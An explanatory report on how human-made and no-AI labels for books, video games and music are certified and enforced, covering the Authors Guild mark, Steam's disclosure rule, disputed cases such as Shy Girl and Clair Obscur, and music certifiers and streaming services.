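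These measures work mainly against impostors and people who produce books by the hundred. Anyone who prints the mark without registering risks exposure, because a reader who looks up the title won't find it. But if an author registers and lies about the text, the entry looks like any other. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* page describes the register as a place "where anyone can verify a book's human origins", but readers can verify only that the author signed. Lit Hub wrongly told its readers that authors "submit their work for third party verification", when the third party checks only identity documents.

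The Guild tries to deter misuse mainly through enforcement after registration. It plans to have at least one employee watch for misuse, and it asks readers to report it. An author who put the mark on an AI-written book could face claims for breach of the licence, trademark infringement and possibly consumer fraud. The FAQ gives no example of a mark the Guild has withdrawn, and Dillon's update includes the number of registrations but not complaints. Even if there were no complaints or withdrawals, that would be little evidence that people wrote the registered books, as long as nobody tests them for AI text.

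### Labels that examine the book or its history

Verify My Writing uses Pangram, a detector popular in publishing, to score each manuscript from 0 to 100. Manuscripts that score at least 95 qualify for a "certified human written" seal. The score reflects both how likely it is that a person wrote the text and how much of the text seems human-written, so a score of 95 does not mean that 95% of the text is human-written. The founder told Friedman that writers pay for the seal out of pride and to stand out, since no agent, publisher or retailer requires it.

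The seal can't rule out that an author used AI to plot a book if doing so left no trace in the prose. Anyone can also buy access to Pangram, so a dishonest author can revise a text until it passes and then submit it.

Books By People works through publishers. A publisher fills in a questionnaire about its practices and policies on AI, becomes a member and registers its titles. Books By People then reviews each title using accounts of how the author created it, the history of the manuscript and what it calls "signature analysis". A title that passes gets the mark and an entry in a public directory, which readers can reach through a QR code. The publisher can also include the certification in the data it sends to shops.

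The organisation advertises this review as quick to complete, which will appeal to busy publishers, but a quick review seems unlikely to account for everything that went into a novel. The UK's Intellectual Property Office has approved the scheme's regulations, but approving them doesn't test whether the reviews catch anyone. The evidence also comes from people who want the mark, so an author who used a chatbot for three chapters can leave those sessions out. Still, a liar has to produce a history that fits the book, which takes more work than signing a form and gives a reviewer more chances to notice something wrong.

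Some companies vouch for books they have worked on themselves. In a press release for its "Human Authored, Edited, and Designed" label, Master Book Builders quotes its editor Yvonne DiVita, who objects to self-certification run by "an organization with no direct involvement in the book". An editor who watches a manuscript develop over several months probably has a better chance of noticing AI text than an outside certifier. But the company is certifying its own work, and refusing the label would embarrass a client.

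Proudly Human, based in Sydney, certifies work in several industries. In April 2026, it announced that it had certified everything made by Manager Tools, a management-training company, including three podcasts, its courses and its books (Proudly Human, 2026). Proudly Human had recently certified its first publisher, Quibble. In the announcement, it compares its mark to organic and fair-trade certification but doesn't explain what it examined. Certifying a company's entire output should require far more evidence than certifying one book.

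### Is a signed warranty better than an honour system?

The Guild rejects the charge that it runs an honour system. Every author who signs a book deal gives the publisher a warranty, which is a legally binding assurance, that the book is original. According to the Guild, no publisher checks this before signing, yet nobody calls publishing contracts an honour system, because authors who break their contract are liable for the consequences.

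Rasenberger made the same case at length in a reply that Friedman published. She argued that most authors are honest and that few would risk "liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars" for a certificate that nobody requires them to have. A simple calculation supports her if authors would really have to pay that much. Suppose an author saves $5,000 worth of work by using AI and would have to pay $200,000 if caught. Ignoring any extra sales from the label, lying is no longer profitable once the chance of having to pay reaches 2.5%. But many authors don't have $200,000. If the Guild could recover only $10,000, the chance would have to reach 50%.

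That chance also depends on the Guild's willingness to sue. Rasenberger said that any lawsuit would cost six figures or more and that the Guild has no "litigation war chest", so it plans to build one from fees. About $2 of a non-member's $10 fee goes on the identity check. If each non-member registers one book, a $100,000 lawsuit would use up the remaining $8 or so from 12,500 registrations, before the Guild has paid for staff or software. That is two and a half times the number of books it had certified by March 2026. The Guild will probably rely on cheaper measures, such as sending warning letters and asking Amazon to take books down.

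The Guild has also been inconsistent about AI use that the author didn't know about. Rasenberger wrote that authors are liable if they register a book they know contains AI-generated text. The FAQ doesn't mention knowledge, and under it any use of the mark on a book with generated text is a breach. Books take years and involve several people, so an author may not know whether AI was used. A commenter on Friedman's article listed questions an author might struggle to answer, such as whether the first editor used AI, or whether AI helped rewrite a paragraph in the third draft. If an editor secretly used a chatbot, the author would not be liable by Rasenberger's account but would be in breach according to the FAQ.

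Friedman worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't entirely honest or who think their own AI use is acceptable. After talking to small presses that ran Pangram on books under contract, she guessed that 25 to 50% of works, particularly in nonfiction, contained some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. The AI-assisted text may include uses that the Guild allows. But those authors had probably signed a warranty like the Guild's model, so her guess is a reason to doubt how well that model works.

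Friedman also doubts that the label is worth much. She knows of no studies showing that certified books are worth more in the market, and publishers don't seem eager to certify theirs. She is a Guild member and has a marketing partnership with it, so she has little reason to criticize the scheme. Her doubt supports Rasenberger's argument, because hardly anyone would lie to get a worthless label. If the scheme succeeded, the reward for lying would grow while the checks stayed the same.

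John Degen, who worked on the Canadian scheme, objects to the demand for proof. One of the first questions he received was how the union would verify that authors used the label honestly. In The Book (and Bird) Room, he links this question to a "gotcha" trend in which people secretly run other writers' work through detectors and publicly denounce them if the result is not completely clean. Degen is right that such accusations can hurt innocent people, and an author may want to make a promise that nobody can check.

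But his union describes the label as "consumer assurance", and a bookshop customer who doesn't know the author has no particular reason to trust them. Nicole Klungle, Friedman's copyeditor and a keen reader of Kindle fiction, told Friedman that she would value a human-authored signal that is "more than 'passed the captcha.'" The Guild's scheme mostly provides evidence that a real person filled in the form, which is less than Klungle wants.

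### Who checks for publishers and prizes?

Without a label, readers have to rely on the publisher, and so do some literary prizes. Thompson (2026) reports in *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position* that the Giller Prize and Writers' Trust awards bar AI-written books but largely leave it to publishers to make sure that people wrote the entries. Elana Rabinovitch, who runs the Giller, says publishers are better placed to know because they work closely with their authors.

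Publishers don't necessarily know whether their authors used AI. Coach House Books asks its authors to affirm in their contracts that their books contain no AI-generated material. BNN Bloomberg's *How Canadian publishers are pushing back against AI* (2026) quotes an email from the publisher's editorial director, Alana Wilcox: "But there is no reliable way to police this". She considers detectors unreliable, and she doesn't want to support AI systems trained on stolen books. If a Coach House novel were up for the Giller, the prize would be relying on a publisher that was itself relying on the author.

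According to *Receipts, Please* (Avis, 2026), Library and Archives Canada now also asks anyone registering an ISBN, the number that identifies a book to shops and libraries, to declare that a human wrote the book. The Canadian Authors Association, which had lobbied for the change, was still waiting to hear how the library would monitor it. A Canadian novelist can now give much the same assurance to her publisher, the national library and her union. Each declaration may give another body grounds to act if she lied, but repeating it doesn't make it stronger evidence that she wrote the book.

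An ordinary publishing contract can be stricter than a human-made label. The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* explains that authors normally warrant that their text is original, which the Guild reads to mean that a human created it. If an author includes more than a minimal amount of AI text without disclosing it, the publisher may be able to end the agreement. An entirely AI-generated plot may also breach the warranty. The novelist who took her plot from a chatbot might therefore be able to keep a Human Authored mark while breaching her publishing contract.

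The publisher can also act much more easily than the Guild, because it controls the print run and can withdraw the book. The Guild controls only a logo and would need help from a shop or a court to get the book off sale. A penalty is more believable when it is easy to impose, but that also makes it easier to impose on an innocent author.

### *Shy Girl* and other disputed books

Hachette published Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* in Britain in autumn 2025 and planned to release it in the United States in April 2026. People online alleged that AI had written it, and a *New York Times* reporter took evidence of this to Hachette. Later that day, Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the book in Britain, after what it called "a thorough and lengthy review of the text". Either Hachette had started the review before the reporter approached it, while the novel was still on sale,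 or the review was shorter than it claimed.

Ballard told the *Times* that she had not used AI to write the novel, but that someone she had hired to edit it had. If that is true, she had the same problem as the Salzburg business whose agency edited its photographs with AI, though she lost a book as a result. Even if her explanation clears her of lying, it might not make the text acceptable to Hachette, which had bought the right to sell a human-written novel.

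The Authors Guild asked what evidence the newspaper had, how Hachette had reviewed the text and whether Ballard had had a chance to respond. Without answers, outsiders can't tell whether Hachette confirmed a breach or mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity. The public allegations came from outside the company, after it had put the novel on sale.

The organisers of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize responded differently to a similar accusation. Readers pointed out that Pangram rated "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, one of the five winning stories, as 100% AI-generated. *Granta*, the magazine that published the story and co-presents the prize, stood by it, as did the Commonwealth Foundation. According to the Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, both noted that detectors are imperfect, although the foundation said it was reviewing its selection process.

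Hachette and the prize's organisers may have had different evidence, so both decisions could be right. But judging by the Guild's accounts, neither appears to have published in advance what it would accept as proof. Without such a standard, an author accused of using AI has little way to predict whether a publisher will defend the book or withdraw it.

In October 2026, the Montreal publisher Les Éditions du Boréal cut ties with the novelist Thélyson Orélien, saying that the metadata of some documents (information stored with the files) showed that he had used AI while writing. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*, had won one French prize and was in contention for others when, in September, people on social media accused him of using AI. He said he had used it only for research. The novel dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award.

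Evidence from the author's own files could be much stronger than suspicion about style. But according to BNN Bloomberg, Boréal didn't specify which metadata it meant, so outsiders can't judge whether the files showed AI writing or the research that Orélien admitted to. And Boréal, like Hachette, announced its findings only after the accusations became public.

Doubts can also stop a book much earlier. In July 2026, Jerry Falade lost a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million after his agents said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI use, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026).

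### Publishers begin to test manuscripts

Some publishers now test a manuscript before they buy it. Penguin Random House has said publicly that it uses AI detection. One of its British divisions, reportedly Cornerstone, ran a novel through the detector Pangram and raised suspicions with the author's agent, who then dropped the author. Friedman (2026) recounts in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* that the author had offered 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans in her defence. Friedman adds that some agents and publishers no longer trust writers' word about whether they used AI.

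The Guild argued that a signature is good enough for readers because it is good enough for publishers, who don't verify what their authors promise. Some publishers now do run checks, which weakens the Guild's defence of its label. The same comparison now supports inspecting the books that carry the label.

An editor can use a test to start a conversation with the author instead of treating the result as a verdict. Pangram marks individual passages, so the editor might learn that one chapter looks entirely human and another entirely generated. Friedman suggests telling the author that AI seems to have played some part and asking how they used it. That is a sensible way to begin, since the author might have used AI in a permitted way, or an overeager freelance editor might have used it. It works less well if the author thinks an honest answer would lose them the deal, and Friedman expects some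 to be tempted to deny everything.

Authors have the least protection before they sign a contract. A publisher that is still considering a manuscript can reject it because of a detector score, without proving anything or giving a reason. The Authors Guild holds that once a publisher has signed, cancelling the book because of accusations or detector results alone would be a material breach of contract, meaning one serious enough to give the author a legal claim. Testing early is therefore cheaper and safer for publishers, but an author may lose a deal because of a false alarm and never find out.

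The Authors Guild tested five detectors on its own old articles, and some rated human writing as mostly AI. It advised publishers never to rely on detectors alone, and to disclose their methods, track their tools' accuracy and give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves. That autumn, its *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) gave guidance on using detectors and dealing with undisclosed AI use. By then publishers had cancelled several books over suspected AI text, and many authors feared a false accusation. The Guild also asks authors to be transparent about their use of AI.

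The Guild promises readers that it will act against authors who misuse its mark, and it also offers legal help to members who are falsely accused. If someone accuses a member whose book carries the mark, the Guild may have to investigate the same person it is supposed to help.

Courts might eventually decide how much evidence a publisher needs, but Friedman sees no sign of anyone bringing a case. Most writers can't afford one. A writer who sued would also have to hand over relevant documents in discovery, which could include old drafts and chatbot conversations. This might be humiliating even for an honest author, and ruinous for one who had used a little AI.

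Publishers are still choosing between contracts and public labels. Belgian publishers are considering a no-AI mark, according to Entangled Text, while the Austrian publishers who rejected a sticker are writing AI disclosure into their contracts instead. A disclosure clause lets an author admit to limited AI use before the book is printed, while the publisher can still ask for a rewrite. It doesn't help readers, who never see the contract. It would also have to cover freelancers to prevent a case like the one Ballard described.

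## What happened to no-AI promises in video games?

The head of a game studio can't account for every voice line and texture (an image wrapped around a surface in a 3D world), because dozens of people may have made them over several years. A novelist has less to take on trust, since she can account for most of the sentences in her book even if she has to rely on her editor for the rest. Game studios still promise to avoid generative AI, and they do so in three ways.

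Some studios publish a pledge or put a "no gen AI" seal on a game's store page, but nobody in particular can enforce it. Other studios sign an eligibility statement to enter an award or exhibit at a trade show. These promises have some force because the organiser can take back the prize or close the stand.

The third way is to stay silent on a store that requires AI disclosure. A developer who leaves the AI questions blank has in effect told the store that the game contains nothing it had to disclose. Buyers can't infer this from silence on a store without such a rule. The Epic Games Store showed no comparable disclosure in November 2025, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026).

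### What Steam asks, and what it leaves out

Valve announced its AI disclosure rule for Steam on 10 January 2024, according to TechRadar's *Steam softens its stance on AI generated content* (2024). Before release, developers fill in a form that separates AI content made during development from content that an AI generates during play. Valve's *Content Survey* gives "art/code/sound/etc" as examples of the first kind. For the second kind, developers must also describe how they prevent the AI from producing illegal content. Much of each answer appears on the game's store page.

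In January 2026, Valve narrowed its AI disclosure rule for Steam. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers now have to disclose pre-generated AI content only if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". Valve explained, as quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, that many development programs now have AI tools built in and that efficiency gains from those tools are "not the focus" of the form.

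The Indie Game Awards have a much stricter rule, under which games "developed using generative AI" cannot be nominated. The two rules give different answers for the same game:

| Use of generative AI | Does Steam require disclosure? | Is the game eligible for an Indie Game Award? |
|---|---|---|
| Art, sound, story or translation in the finished game | Yes | No |
| Content generated during play | Yes | No |
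| Store page and marketing images | Yes | Unclear |
| Code written with an AI helper | No | No, if the rule is read literally |
| Placeholder art replaced before release | No | No |
| A chatbot used for office work | No | Unclear |

A studio could therefore generate all its early concept art and write its code with AI, and truthfully disclose nothing on Steam. A buyer who took the missing label to mean that the game was made without AI would be wrong. Some people in the industry want a stricter rule. *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) cites a GamesIndustry.biz survey from March 2026 in which 88.4% of games workers supported disclosure, and close to half disagreed with limiting it to content that players consume.

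Valve's staff compare the developer's answers about AI use with the game before release. Valve's *Review Process* describes how reviewers install each game on a freshly wiped machine, play it and compare it with its store page. The guide covers crashes, languages and saved games in detail, but its advice on AI is mainly to remember to answer the questions. Playing a game is a good way to find crashes and may reveal visible AI errors, such as a character with six fingers, but it can't show whether a person or a machine painted a normal-looking portrait.

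Valve's reviewers are also very busy. Dent's *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* (2026) reported a backlog caused by a surge of new games, many made with AI. Valve's *Updates to the Pre-Release Review Process* (2026), published on 3 November, said that reviewers check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use, and that reviews were taking up to 12 business days. Steam released 5,253 games that month, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026), or about 250 per working day. At the end of the month, Valve cancelled its February 2027 festival of game demos, citing review delays.

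Once Valve approves a game, the developer can't change its answers without contacting support. Players can report problems, and Valve's staff assess the reports. In practice, this leaves much of the checking to customers who have already bought the game.

### How many games disclose AI?

*'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (McFerran, 2026) reports a count of more than 63,000 games, in which the share of new Steam games disclosing AI rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 26.4% in October 2025 and 49.9% in October 2026. A reasonable estimate for 2025 as a whole is about one in five, since 17.9% of the paid games from that year in Burton's sample had a disclosure. In November 2026, 2,790 new releases (53%) disclosed AI. The share kept rising after Valve narrowed the rule, so a broader definition can't explain the increase.

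Some published counts are unreliable. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* says that nearly 8,000 games released in the first half of 2025 disclosed AI use. Steam had 21,170 releases that whole year, so this would be roughly three quarters of the releases in those months, which doesn't fit the 26.4% in October. The figure may cover all AI-disclosing games then on the store.

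All these numbers come from developers' own statements, and McFerran thinks the true share is almost certainly higher because developers often hide AI use to avoid a backlash. Video Games Chronicle cites a 2025 Game Developers Conference survey in which 52% of developers said they worked at companies that use generative AI. That figure isn't directly comparable with a share of games, and much of that use would not need to be disclosed, but it suggests that disclosures capture only part of the industry's AI use.

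A few developers disclose more than they have to. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* questions why the remake carries a disclosure if, as its developer maintained, everything in the finished game is "human-crafted". The counts are therefore not quite a minimum for games that contain AI content, though they are a minimum for games whose makers used AI.

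They also don't measure how much AI a game contains. A disclosure can mean one AI-made texture or a game built mostly from generated material. Bazzaz and Cooper cite a study by Zhang of 584 disclosure statements from 2024, which ranged from a single vague phrase to a detailed explanation.

Buyers can't tell how far to trust a missing disclosure, because nobody knows what share of games contain AI content that Steam's rule covers. Suppose the share was 60% in November, and that all of the 53% of games with disclosures contained such content. Then developers were hiding AI use in 7 of every 47 games without a disclosure, or about 15%. If the share had been 70%, they would have been hiding it in about 36%.

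### Does disclosure punish honest developers?

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, is a prominent opponent of Steam's AI disclosure rule. In November 2025 he argued that an AI tag makes no sense for a game store, because AI will be involved in nearly all future production. By June 2026 he was calling the requirement irresponsible and a "Scarlet Letter" (Hunt, 2026, *Epic Games CEO says Steam's AI disclosures are a "Scarlet Letter"*). GamesRadar+'s *Still mad at Valve for Steam's AI disclosures* quotes his complaint that developers must write "a political statement to be used against them by the hate mob".

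Several developers disagreed. The composer Joris de Man said that players have a right to know, and the developer Mike Bithell called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance". David Goldfarb, founder of the studio The Outsiders, pointed out that players still bought *Arc Raiders*, a popular shooter that used AI. He was less sure whether the rule hurts small teams that need AI to survive, according to *Epic執行長批Steam強制揭露AI影響開發者生計 Valve多年來阻礙遊戲業發展* (薯泥, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

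Sweeney has an interest in the outcome, because Epic runs a rival store and is reorganising its own work around AI. His two arguments are also in tension. The label will soon stop distinguishing between games if nearly all of them use AI, but many buyers must care whether a game uses AI if the label is reducing developers' sales now.

He has a point, though, that the rule hurts a studio that admits using AI more than one that hides it and never gets caught. Removing the label would not fix that, because buyers who want to avoid AI would then have only studios' pledges to rely on, and a studio can break those just as secretly.

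### *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*

The best-documented breach involves *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game that the French studio Sandfall Interactive released in April 2025 and one of the most acclaimed games of that year. Engadget's *The Indie Game Awards snatches back two trophies from Clair Obscur* (2025) shows that on 26 April a player posted pictures of textures that looked AI-generated and asked others to say if that was wrong. According to AV Club, the screenshots that circulated showed a pillar covered in posters with generated text and images. Sandfall replaced the texture in an update without announcing it.

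In July, Sandfall told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that it had used "some, not much" generative AI. After that, anyone looking into the game could find both the pictures and this admission.

Sandfall nevertheless entered the game for the Indie Game Awards, which the company Six One Indie organises. GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur* (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that a Sandfall representative "agreed that no gen AI was used" in the game's development. On 18 December the game won Debut Game and Game of the Year, and the same day Sandfall confirmed to the organisers that it had used AI art during production.

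Two days later, the organisers withdrew both awards. Video Games Chronicle's *Clair Obscur* (2025) reported that the runners-up received them instead, *Blue Prince* for Game of the Year and *Sorry We're Closed* for Debut Game.

In a later update to the *El País* article, Sandfall explained that it had briefly experimented with the new technology in 2022. It had meant the AI image as a placeholder, which then ended up in the released game by accident, and the game no longer contained any AI-made assets. (An asset is any picture, sound or model that goes into a game.)

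The organisers' rule covers how a studio develops a game, so Sandfall would have been ineligible even if it had replaced every placeholder before release. Its defence may all be true, but it doesn't answer their objection. The defence would make more sense against a promise about the finished product, because Sandfall would have broken that promise only briefly and apparently by mistake.

The representative may have been dishonest, or may not have known about an experiment from three years earlier. Either way, the organisers relied on a signature when a web search would have told them more. Engadget partly blamed the organisers because the evidence had been public for months. Self-certification failed even though this case was very easy to check.

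Only the body that had the rule punished the game. *Expedition 33* won nine prizes at The Game Awards that month, including Game of the Year, although the pictures had been circulating since April. It had sold 5 million copies by October. The discovery may have cost Sandfall some sales, but losing two trophies is a small penalty for a game that successful. The runners-up also lost out, because they were not recognized as winners at the ceremony.

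### A demo, a convention and a trailer

In June 2026, players spotted AI-generated paintings in the free Steam demo of *1666 Amsterdam*, an action game led by Patrice Désilets, who created the *Assassin's Creed* series. Gerblick (2026) reported in *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo* that Désilets's studio, Panache Digital Games, apologised for the "oversight" and promised that the full game would contain no AI-generated assets. The paintings didn't break this promise, because the studio made it after players had found them.

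Désilets later explained, according to GamesRadar+'s *With gen AI assets cut from Assassin's Creed creator's new game demo*, that the small team had used AI two or three years earlier to try out many variations of an idea. The AI pictures stayed in the game, and the team saw them so often that "we didn't even realize it was AI anymore". An illustrator has since replaced them. The known consequences were an apology, some extra work and bad publicity shortly after the game's reveal.

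His explanation is believable. The people who know a game best have looked at its temporary art for years, so they are the least likely to notice that it is still there, which is a practical problem for internal checks. A studio that wants to keep its promise would do better to mark every AI-made file as temporary on the day someone creates it, and then search for the mark before release. This would catch honest mistakes, but not files that an artist left unmarked.

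UK Games Expo, a convention for tabletop games, broke its own no-AI rule. In September 2026 it banned AI-generated text and art from its trade halls. Exhibitors who sell such work risk having their stand closed immediately and losing their fee. In October the Expo posted a graphic on social media promoting an exhibitor, and artists and attendees recognised AI-generated elements in it.

Girdwood (2026), in *UK Games Expo apologises after social media post*, quotes the organisers' explanation that a member of their content team had made the picture in a design program with the usual layers and filters, one of which contained an AI tool the designer hadn't intended to use. The Expo apologised in full and promised to avoid such filters. A ban on what exhibitors bring into the halls may not cover a social media post, but the organisers didn't use that as an excuse.

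The mistake resembles the one on the Salzburg website, where an agency made AI edits without the owners' knowledge, but here a member of staff made it. The organisers lost some goodwill, while an exhibitor who used the same filter on a product could lose the stand and the fee. Girdwood wonders whether the Expo would be as forgiving with an exhibitor. The rule is hard to apply fairly because it treats an accidental filter like a fully generated product, and the organisers' own mistake shows how easy it is to break.

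The accusation against *The James Pond Legacy*, a collection of 12 old platform games, remains disputed. When its publisher, System 3, released a trailer in August 2026, viewers accused it of using AI for the 3D characters. Parrish (2026), in *People With Eyes Accuse System 3 Devs Of Using Gen AI*, lists evidence including strange-looking hands and a flat, matte finish on every character. Some viewers also suspected the song. System 3 temporarily closed the comments, then stated that "no generative AI was used" in the trailer or the character artwork.

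The company also published a blog post about how its artists had turned one character, an armed cow, from old pixel art into a 3D model. The post made things worse because critics noticed that the cow's arm cannon, originally a milk container, had become a generic blaster, and they argued that a human artist would have understood the joke. The accusations continued when System 3 reopened the comments.

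The visual evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, though Parrish clearly considers the matter settled. A hurried artist can also misread a few dozen pixels, and plenty of 3D models made by people have a matte finish. Unlike Sandfall and Panache, System 3 has made no admission, and there is no public evidence from the files. If System 3 is telling the truth, it has been punished for a breach that never happened. If it isn't, it has lost some credibility but can maintain its denial, because nobody outside the company can prove it false.

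### What do the known cases have in common?

A common explanation for these breaches is that temporary art is left in a version that players see, and *Expedition 33* and *1666 Amsterdam* both fit it. AV Club mentions *The Alters* as another game with AI placeholders, though its developers had also used AI for some subtitles. The breach at UK Games Expo involved marketing, as did the dispute over *James Pond*, which began with a trailer.

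In another similar case from October 2026, Steam Hype, the site that published McFerran's article, reported that Jagex had admitted using generative AI in a trailer for its online game *RuneScape*. It quoted the studio as stating, "We don't use GenAI to create our games, artwork or creative assets." A trailer is arguably not part of a game, but it is much harder to argue that it isn't a creative asset.

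None of these studios blamed contractors, though people often do. The Salzburg agency and the editor whom Mia Ballard blamed for the AI text in *Shy Girl* show that outside workers can cause a breach. In games, only placeholders and marketing appear to be common routes to a breach, and there are too few cases to establish how common they are.

Players, viewers or artists raised the alarm in every case where reports identify who did. They rely on what they can see and hear, so they find odd posters and badly drawn hands but are unlikely to find AI-written code, a plot that came from a chatbot, or a generated picture that a skilled artist has painted over. Marketing may turn up so often in these cases partly because trailers and posts are free to view and many people watch them closely.

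Popular games also get far more scrutiny. Suppose each player has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing an AI image and posting about it. With 300 players, the chance that anybody does is about 3%. It takes about 2,500 players to reach the 22% chance of discovery that kept a firm honest in the earlier example, and with 5 million players discovery is practically certain. These numbers are invented, but more than a quarter of the games in fragwyz's data had no reviews, so many developers are at the lower end of the range.

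This makes it hard to interpret Chen's finding that games with over 1,000 reviews disclose AI less often than others. Bigger studios can afford more artists and have more to lose, so they may use less AI. But they can also afford to retouch AI output better, so they may just be hiding it more successfully.

Accidents are probably also over-represented among the known cases, because a forgotten placeholder stays in plain sight, while a studio that deliberately breaks its promise will try to remove the evidence. Outsiders also rely almost entirely on the organisations involved to explain how the AI got in. A studio that used AI on purpose would have good reason to say it forgot to replace a placeholder, since that is about the most forgivable explanation available.

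## What do no-AI promises in music and film rest on?

Players noticed the AI-generated posters in *Expedition 33* because they looked wrong, but listeners rarely get such an obvious clue. The French streaming service Deezer had the polling firm Ipsos play two AI songs and one human song to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% couldn't tell which was which, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, only 3% passed, while one in eight would have passed by flipping a coin for each song, so the AI songs seem to have misled listeners rather than just left them unsure.

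Certifiers, stores and charts therefore have to do much of the checking that players do for games. Films pose a further problem, because no single person knows everything that went into one.

### Four million certificates

Humanable, a company that certifies music as made without generative AI, launched at a Nashville festival in September 2024. Members pay $6.95 a month, plus $1 per song. According to Kill the DJ's *Musicians Register with Humanable to Keep AI from Taking Their Streams*, the artist swears in an affidavit, under penalty of perjury, that the song is free of AI. The artist can then put Humanable's mark on album covers and advertising.

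The company's chief executive, Tim Wipperman, explained the procedure in The Bluegrass Standard's *Humanable*. Artists first register as humans and receive a personal identifier. They then upload each song with some information and vouch for it, and the song gets its own identifier. Wipperman argues that bots "don't have social security numbers and driver's licenses", but a person who uploads a generated song has both. Like the Authors Guild's identity check, registration only helps trace a liar after someone has detected the lie by other means.

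Humanable had certified 3.4 million songs by 10 February 2025 (Hahnen, 2025, *Tim Wipperman Joins Humanable As CEO*), or about 23,000 a day since launch. Playing three minutes of each would take 170,000 hours, or 85 years of full-time work, so nobody can have listened to more than a small fraction of them.

Most of the certified songs probably arrived in bulk. Wipperman told the local television station NewsChannel 5 that Humanable was bringing in catalogues of songs already on the market. The station's report, *Songwriters are flocking to Humanable to prevent AI from stealing their streams*, put the total at 4 million. The music distributor Symphonic (2025) also began letting its clients certify their songs. In July 2025 it was still giving the total as 3.4 million.

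Humanable therefore relies mainly on the word of each song's artist or rights holder. Wipperman also mentioned "audit processes as checks to be sure everyone is truthful", but he didn't describe them.

For old songs, the release date is better evidence that no AI was used than the signature on a certificate. *Guy Clark Estate Joins The Humanable Movement* (Hollabaugh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the songwriter's estate certified everything he and his wife Susanna had recorded through Humanable, including his Grammy-winning 2013 folk album *My Favorite Picture of You*. The estate's president vouched that the couple wrote their songs with "zero assistance from machines". She can't have watched them write every song, but she is surely right, because nobody could have generated such an album in 2013. The Writers' Union of Canada leaves out books from before 2020 for much the same reason.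 Humanable's total includes old songs, so it is a poor measure of how many recent songs, which buyers might doubt, are certified.

Humanable also earns a dollar for each song it certifies, which gives it little financial reason to turn songs away. The Musical Form Institute, a much smaller certifier, analyzes the first two submissions for free and then charges $2 per song, whether or not the recording passes. Its analysts check each recording against a published standard that rules out generative AI, pitch correction and "grid correction" (shifting notes onto the exact beat).

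Even so, the institute takes the artist's word about AI by default. Musical Form Institute's *Recording Production Certification and Public Registry* recommends an "attestation-first" review, in which no AI detector is run on the song unless an analyst requests it and the artist agrees. The certificate in Musical Form Institute's *Ancient Giant · One* (2026), issued in October, is number 64. If the institute numbers its certificates in order, it had issued dozens by reviewing songs individually, while Humanable's count was in the millions.

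Humanable extended its certification to films, podcasts, audiobooks and photography in March 2026, according to *Humanable Expands AI-Free Certification Process* (Hahnen, 2026). A songwriter can swear to how she wrote a song alone at home, but it is much less clear who could honestly swear to how a film was made.

### Stores that ban or tag AI music

In January 2026, Bandcamp, an online shop where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music made wholly or in "substantial part" by AI. The rule applies to everyone who uploads music there, whether or not they advertise their songs as human-made. MusicRadar's *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound* (2026) reports that Bandcamp asked listeners to flag music that seems to rely heavily on AI. Bandcamp's staff review those reports, and the policy, as quoted by Blunt Magazine, allows the company to remove music "on suspicion of being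 AI generated".

Bandcamp's ban is easy to enforce because the company never has to prove that a track was made with AI. But the ban relies on listeners' reports, and Deezer's survey suggests that most listeners can't tell AI music from human music, so honest musicians risk being falsely reported. A musician who expects to lose her page to a false report has less reason to avoid AI.

Deezer relies on detection software, which has scanned new uploads since January 2025. Deezer keeps tracks that the software identifies as fully AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and in June 2025 it began tagging them for listeners. The system doesn't require musicians to promise anything, but a tag can reveal that a musician broke a no-AI promise made elsewhere.

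AI tracks made up about 44% of daily uploads in April 2026, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By June, around 90,000 were uploaded each day. Reports that AI passed 50% of uploads refer to peak days in June, not a yearly average.

People listen to very little fully AI-generated music. It gets between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning someone faked plays to collect royalties, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. If fraud continued at the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI tracks would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Deezer's own restrictions hold that share down, and the company sells its AI detector to others, so it gains when the music business worries about AI. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those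 that nobody had streamed for six months.

Most of the people uploading these AI tracks have probably never claimed to be human musicians, so they haven't broken a promise. But there are now so many of these tracks that, on a store that doesn't screen its uploads, an unlabeled new song by an unknown artist could be about as likely to be AI-generated as made by a person.

### What iHeart guarantees

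The American radio company iHeartMedia tells listeners that it is "Guaranteed Human", and it has applied to register the phrase as a trademark. RadioInsight's *iHeart Launches Anti-AI Guaranteed Human Campaign* reproduces a memo to staff from Tom Poleman, who runs the company's national programming. In it, Poleman promises that iHeart doesn't use AI-generated presenters. His promise about music is narrower and covers only AI songs with synthetic singers who pass for human.

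Read literally, iHeart's promise allows a generated backing track under a human voice, or a singer everyone knows is artificial. RadioInsight was told of a stricter rule, under which the company would allow no AI on air at all but would keep using it behind the scenes. A listener who hears only the slogan can't tell which version iHeart means.

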